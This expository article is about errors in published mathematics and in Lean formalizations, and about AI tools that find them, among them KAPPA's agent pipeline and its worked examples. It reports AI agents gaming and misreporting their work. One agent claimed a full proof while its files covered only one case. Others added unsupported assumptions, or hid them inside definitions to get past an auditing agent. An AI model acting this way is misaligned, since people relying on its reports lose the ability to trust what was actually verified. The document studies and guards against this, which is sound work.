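Careful human work reduces these errors but doesn't eliminate them. FormalConjectures is a public collection, mainly of open problems, stated in Lean. Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues (2026) report in *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* that by October 2, 2026, the collection contained 3,604 statements and its maintainers had merged 511 fixes for incorrect formalizations. That is about one fix for every seven statements, although fixes and statements may not match one to one. Open problems are especially prone to these errors because they have no known proof,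 and a known proof that failed in Lean would expose a mistake in the statement.

A formal statement can also be stronger than its source. *ProofVMM* (2026) includes an audit of a joint project to find faster ways to multiply whole numbers. The audit found three formal targets that omit conditions the original proposals depended on. Proving such a target would also establish the proposal, but the argument for the proposal cannot prove the target because it relies on those conditions.

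Browning and colleagues spent ten months formalizing the main theorems of 50 papers from the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal. They wrote every formal statement by hand and reviewed each one carefully. AI models then audited the statements and found mistakes in 11 of them, which the team fixed before publication. The audit also found that seven of the papers had left out an assumption their theorems needed. By October 2, outside groups had submitted accepted proofs of 40 of the statements. The proofs show that those 40 statements are true, but some could still be vacuously true or easier to prove than the original theorems.

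## Missing conditions found by checking published proofs line by line

A Lean proof of a published theorem shows that the theorem is true, but not that the published proof is correct, because the Lean proof may use a different argument. *KAPPA* (She and Wang, 2026) describes software that checks the published proof itself, using AI agents that translate it into Lean step by step and report where a step fails.

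### How KAPPA checks a proof

For each theorem, lemma or corollary, the agents work as follows:

1. A drafter writes the statement in Lean and divides the paper's proof into steps, with "sorry" in place of each proof.
2. A reviewer compares the draft with the printed text and rejects it if they differ. When a draft passes, the software stores a fingerprint of the statement, so any later change is visible.
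3. A prover fills in the steps along the paper's route. If the paper gives no valid reason for a step, the prover leaves a gap and goes on to the next one.
4. An auditor recompiles everything, compares the fingerprints and lists what the proof depends on.

No agent reviews its own work. Before KAPPA records that the paper contains a mistake, another agent has to confirm it, if possible by checking a counterexample in Lean.

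When a paper relies on an outside result, KAPPA adds that result to the Lean theorem as a named hypothesis. A false hypothesis would make the theorem vacuously true, so somebody has to check each one. In one test, a drafter stated a false version of an outside result, and the reviewer rejected the draft partly for that reason.

Each result gets one of four verdicts:

- Verified unconditionally: Lean accepts the paper's argument without any outside results.
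- Verified conditionally: Lean accepts the argument, but it uses named hypotheses that a person still has to check.
- Issue recorded: the agents have confirmed a problem in the statement or the proof.
- Unfinished: the agents reached no conclusion, for example because Mathlib lacks a definition.

The table shows the main types of fault. The example of a missing assumption comes from a published paper, and the others come from short papers that She and Wang wrote for testing.

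| Fault | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Error | The printed conclusion is false | "x² ≥ x for every real x" fails at x = 1/2 |
| Failed argument | The reason for a step is wrong, but the conclusion may be true | A proof relies on the harmonic mean of two numbers being at most the smaller one. For 1 and 4 it is 1.6, but the lemma is true |
| Missing assumption | A step needs a condition that the paper does not state | A test for membership in a class of distributions omits a condition, so a variable that always equals 0 passes |
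| Unclear domain | The conclusion depends on how one reads an ambiguous term | "p(1 − p)/n > 0 on the unit interval" fails if the interval includes 0 and 1 |

A missing assumption in this sense is a hidden assumption. If leaving it out makes the printed conclusion false, as in the original Adam theorem, the omission counts as an error. KAPPA puts its own translation mistakes in separate classes, and these do not count against the paper.

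### A gap in a theorem about Hamiltonian Monte Carlo

Statisticians often need random draws from a distribution known only as a formula. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo produces them by simulating a frictionless ball rolling over a landscape. If the density at x is proportional to e^(−U(x)), the height of the landscape is U(x), so probable values lie in the valleys. In each round, the sampler gives the ball a random momentum p, simulates its path in L short steps of size ε, and compares the total energy, U(x) + p²/2, at the start and the end. If the energy has not risen, the ball stays at its new position. If it has risen by Δ, the sampler accepts the new position with probability e^(−Δ) and otherwise returns the ball to its starting point. A real frictionless ball would conserve energy, so the rejections correct for errors in the simulation.

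In *On the Geometric Ergodicity of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo*, Livingstone, Betancourt and colleagues (2016) studied when the sampler is geometrically ergodic, meaning that the gap between the distribution of the ball's position and the target distribution shrinks at least as fast as the powers of some fixed number below 1 (such as 0.9, 0.81, 0.729), up to a constant that depends on the starting point. One corollary covers densities on the line whose tails have the form e^(−α|x|^β), where a larger β means thinner tails and a bell curve has β = 2. According to the corollary, the sampler is geometrically ergodic for β from 1 to 2 (with a small enough ε at 2), but not for β below 1 or above 2.

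When the exponent is above 2, the landscape gets so steep far out that the simulation overshoots. Suppose U(x) = x⁴/4, ε = 0.1 and the ball starts at x = 40 with no momentum. The slope there is 40³ = 64,000, so the first step moves the ball by 64,000ε²/2 = 320, to −280. The energy at −280 is vastly higher, so the sampler is practically certain to reject the move, and a ball that starts far out can stay there for a very long time.

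The paper calls the corollary a direct consequence of an earlier theorem. That theorem requires the slope of U, far from the centre, to at least triple whenever the distance doubles. For this family the slope is proportional to |x|^(β−1), so doubling the distance multiplies it by 2^(β−1). This factor is at least 3 only when β is at least 1 + log₂ 3 (about 2.585). At β = 2.5, for example, it is 2.83. The theorem's mathematical assumption therefore fails for β between 2 and 2.585, so the paper had not proved its corollary.

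KAPPA found the gap in the uncorrected version, without network access. It proved in Lean that the condition fails throughout this range and holds for every larger β. Its suggested repairs included replacing the factor of 2 with a larger constant. Livingstone and colleagues had already posted a corrigendum in September 2026, seven years after the paper appeared in a journal. They describe the fault as a "consequential typographical error" and thank the researchers who wrote a 2026 preprint on a related sampler for pointing it out.

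The corrected condition is that the slope at least triples when the distance triples. The corollary still holds because its slope then grows by a factor of 3^(β−1), which is more than 3 for every β above 2. This weaker condition is enough for the proof because the ball's distance from the centre at least triples at every step. The slopes must triple because the final momentum contains half of the last slope and all of the intermediate ones. If each slope is at most a third of the next, the earlier ones add up to less than half of the last (1/3 + 1/9 + … = 1/2) and cannot cancel that half. With a ratio of 2.83, they could add up to 55% of the last slope.

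KAPPA also reported that the proof of one lemma uses the slope condition, although the lemma does not state it. The corrigendum makes the same point and shows that the lemma is true without the condition. This case is a weaker test than the others because She and Wang knew about the correction when they chose which six results to check.

### A stopping rule that turns a fair bet into a profit

The second case, a false conclusion, comes from *Valid sequential inference on probability forecast performance* (Henzi and Ziegel, 2021), which compares two series of forecasts, p and q, for events such as rain. The paper tests the hypothesis that p is at least as good as q using an e-value, a non-negative quantity whose expected value is at most 1 if the hypothesis is true. An e-value is like the money a gambler has after starting with 1 and betting against the hypothesis. By Markov's inequality,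 if the hypothesis is true, the e-value has at most a 5% chance of exceeding 20.

E-values are attractive mainly because a user can look at the results so far and decide when to stop. In a simulation by Henzi and Ziegel, common tests that should reject a true hypothesis at most 5% of the time rejected it up to 15% of the time when users could stop this way.

If forecasts look h days ahead, the user places new bets before the old ones have settled. The original paper stated that the expected value stays at most 1 whatever stopping rule the user follows. This is false when h is 2 or more, and KAPPA found a counterexample with a single coin flip:

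- Forecasts look two days ahead. The events of days 3 and 4 both happen if a fair coin lands heads, and neither happens if it lands tails.
- For day 4, p gives a probability of 1/4 and q gives 3/4. The true probability is 1/2, so p is exactly as good as q and the hypothesis holds.
- On day 2, the user bets half of the capital on the day-4 event. The bet returns double the stake if the event happens and nothing if it does not.
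- The user stops on day 3 if that day's event has not happened, and otherwise on day 4.

After tails, the user stops before the losing bet has settled, so the capital still counts as 1. After heads, the bet pays and the capital is 1/2 + 1 = 3/2. The expected value is (1 + 3/2)/2 = 5/4. If the user always waited until day 4, the expected value would be (1/2 + 3/2)/2 = 1.

When the expected value is 5/4 instead of 1, Markov's upper bound on the probability of an e-value above 20 rises from 5% to 6.25%. Henzi and Ziegel published a correction in 2022 that evaluates the bets h − 1 days after the user stops, when all the bets placed before the stopping day have settled. In the example, this brings the expected value back to 1.

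The faulty proof assumed that the e-value on day t has an expected value of at most 1 given everything the user knows that day. That includes the e-value itself, so the assumption would mean that the e-value never exceeds 1. The paper's preceding proposition limits only the e-value's average over all possible outcomes.

### Minor errors in the same papers

The third published case is a 2025 paper by Arab, Lando and Oliveira. Its main theorem is that, for a class of heavy-tailed distributions, a weighted average of independent draws is at least as likely as a single draw to exceed any given value. The theorem is true, but one step of the proof drops a term that is never positive and treats the result as a lower bound, when it is an upper bound. Arab, Lando and Oliveira published a new argument in 2026. KAPPA located the faulty step and suggested a shorter repair, which She and Wang checked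 by hand.

KAPPA also found faults in seven of the paper's other results. Three of these results omit the condition that the variable has no probability at or below 0. Two theorems are false as printed. One fails for the function max(x − 1, 0), which maps every value below 1 to 0, where the class allows no probability. None of these faults affects the main theorem.

In the forecasting paper, KAPPA found two more slips in proofs of true theorems. One proof includes the claim that a losing bet always leaves some money, but the theorem allows the user to stake everything. She and Wang confirmed all nine additional findings by hand and found no false alarms in the three papers.

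### The same model without the kit

To test what KAPPA adds, She and Wang also gave the papers directly to Claude Opus 5.5, the stronger of its two models. They ran it as an agent with Lean and in a chat without tools. Both setups found the published error in all three papers. The table covers the 23 results in those papers.

| | KAPPA | Agent with Lean | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results classified correctly | 23 | 20 | 21 |
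| Results proved in Lean as printed, without conditions | 15 | 12 | 0 |
| Verdicts with an undisclosed assumption, a narrowed statement or no Lean evidence | 0 | 6 | 13 |

The model could find the published errors without KAPPA or Lean. KAPPA's main advantage is that other people can check its verdicts. The agent's claims were harder to check. It reported that it had proved a theorem about two forecasts p and q, but its Lean files covered only the case in which p is smaller than q, and she and Wang discovered this only by reading every file. But the agent sometimes proved outside results that KAPPA left as hypotheses.

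The first check of each published paper cost between $36 and $65 and took two to three hours. Checking the corrected versions cost another $15 to $31 each. The first draft of each report that KAPPA wrote for authors contained between 9 and 25 errors, which a separate agent found before delivery.

She and Wang state several limits. AI reviewers judge whether a Lean statement matches the printed one, so a person should still read the Lean statement. KAPPA cannot finish results that need mathematics missing from its version of Mathlib. The tests covered only 42 results from seven papers and checked each once, which is too little to establish how often KAPPA makes mistakes. Two of the three published corrections appeared before the models' training data ended, so the models may have seen them, although no transcript mentions a correction. The counterexamples are valid either way, because anyone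 can recompile them.

### How common such mistakes are

She and Wang selected papers with known errors, so their results do not show how common errors are. Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *To Err Is Human*, ran a checker based on GPT-5 on 2,500 randomly chosen papers from two leading AI conferences and a journal. The checker flagged an average of 4.66 mistakes per paper.

The checker counted only mistakes with a clear right answer. These included incorrect derivations and false definitions, but also typos in equations, wrong figure numbers and tables that didn't match the text. It ignored grammar, writing quality and novelty. It classed 54% of the mistakes as mathematical. In 24% to 36% of papers, depending on the venue, it flagged at least one mistake that could change a result or mislead readers.

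Experts examined 316 of the flagged mistakes and confirmed 263, a precision of 83.2%. They judged 86 of the 263 to be substantive. The checker had labeled 76 as substantive, including only 62 of the experts' 86. In one false alarm, the text-recognition software had dropped a square root from a correct formula.

To measure how many mistakes the checker misses, the researchers planted 90 in copies of their own papers, and the checker found 60% of them. If both rates applied to all the papers, there would be an average of about 6.5 real mistakes per paper (4.66 × 0.832 / 0.6). This estimate is rough because the 316 cases came from papers with at least one potentially substantive flag, and planted mistakes may be easier or harder to find than natural ones.

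Some of the confirmed mistakes invalidate a theorem. A 2020 conference paper on control used data from random actions to bound a learned model's error for any fixed plan of action. Its proof divides the plan's probability density by that of the random actions. But a fixed plan puts all its probability on a single action and has no density, so the ratio is undefined. According to Bianchi and colleagues, this error invalidates three of the paper's four main theoretical results.

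A 2021 theorem states that a type of graph network gives different graphs different outputs if its component functions give different inputs different outputs. Suppose one graph has two unconnected nodes with the values 0 and 2, and another has two unconnected nodes with the values 1 and 3. A layer that swaps 0 with 1 and 2 with 3 meets the theorem's condition. The network pools the values from before and after the layer, so both graphs produce the collection 0, 1, 2, 3, and the theorem is false.

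Leading mathematics journals also print theorems with missing conditions, but the conditions are usually trivial. Browning and colleagues list the missing assumptions that AI audits found in seven *Annals of Mathematics* papers. A theorem by Gowers, Green, Manners and Tao needs a set to be nonempty. One by Bhargava about polynomials of degree n is false for n = 2. Another bounds a positive probability by a multiple of log ℓ, which is 0 when ℓ = 1, so it needs ℓ to be at least 2. An expert would supply these conditions without noticing, and adding them doesn't change the intended claims. The gap in the Hamiltonian Monte Carlo paper was more serious because it left a range of distributions without a proof.

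### Errors that checkers miss

Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, tested AI checkers on 100 mathematics papers containing 109 errors that their authors later corrected. A language model either read the whole paper or used the researchers' method, which rewrites each proof in ordinary language as short modules and checks them separately. Each module states its premises, conclusion and proof. After eight runs, both approaches still missed roughly 40% of the known errors, although the modular method missed fewer. Both also reported several other errors per paper, some of which may be real because the authors' correction notes may not list every mistake.

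The modules help by putting a result next to the claim that relies on it. In one competition proof, an early result is that a set cannot contain both a number and its negative. The proof later uses this result to conclude that all the nonzero members have the same sign, but the set {1, −2} satisfies the result and has members of both signs.

The test on the 100 papers used GPT-5.4 mini, a small model, so stronger models may miss fewer errors. Barkallah and colleagues used GPT-5.5 to run both methods on 16 AI-written proofs of research problems, in which expert referees had found 24 errors. In a single run, the modular method found 66% of the errors and direct reading found 54%. About three quarters of the errors each method reported were real.

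A clean report from such a checker is therefore only moderate evidence that a paper has no serious errors. Suppose 20 of 100 papers contain one serious error each, and a checker finds 60% of the errors and raises no false alarms. It will pass 88 papers, and 8 of those (about 9%) will contain an error. An unconditional verdict from KAPPA is stronger evidence because Lean has accepted every step. The remaining risk is mainly that the Lean statement differs from the printed one.

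### Assumptions that AI agents add

Formalization can also introduce conditions that the source does not contain. An AI agent that cannot prove a step may add it to the theorem as an assumption. Lean then accepts the proof without any "sorry", but the theorem is weaker than intended. Wei, Zheng and colleagues (2026) call this "hypothesis laundering" in *Hypothesis-Disciplined Multi-Agent Automated Formalization of Asymptotic Statistical Theory*.

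They formalized five major theorems from a textbook on the behaviour of estimators in large samples. An auditing agent sorted every assumption into one of four classes:

- The book states it, either in the theorem or in the proof.
- The book's wording implies it. For example, a distribution that "has a covariance matrix" must have finite variances.
- Lean needs it to express the statement, and the auditor can say exactly why.
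- It has no basis in the book. The agents then have to remove it, unless they find evidence that the theorem needs it and a person approves.

One of the five theorems gives a lower bound on the worst-case risk of an estimator. The book states it for every "bowl-shaped" loss function and every sequence of estimators, but the proof begins by adding one restriction on the loss and one on the estimators. The Lean version states both restrictions in the theorem.

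While working on this theorem, the agents proposed four further assumptions that the book does not make. One required the loss to grow without limit as the error grows. That excludes any capped loss, even a bowl-shaped one such as squared error capped at 1. Lean accepted the resulting proof, but the auditor rejected all four assumptions, and the agents found a different proof that did not need them.

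In another of the five theorems, the agents responded to a similar rejection by moving two unsupported assumptions into the definitions. The theorem's list of assumptions no longer included them, and Lean still accepted everything. The auditor caught this because it also compares each definition with the book. Wei and colleagues report that no unsupported assumptions remain in the final versions of the five theorems.
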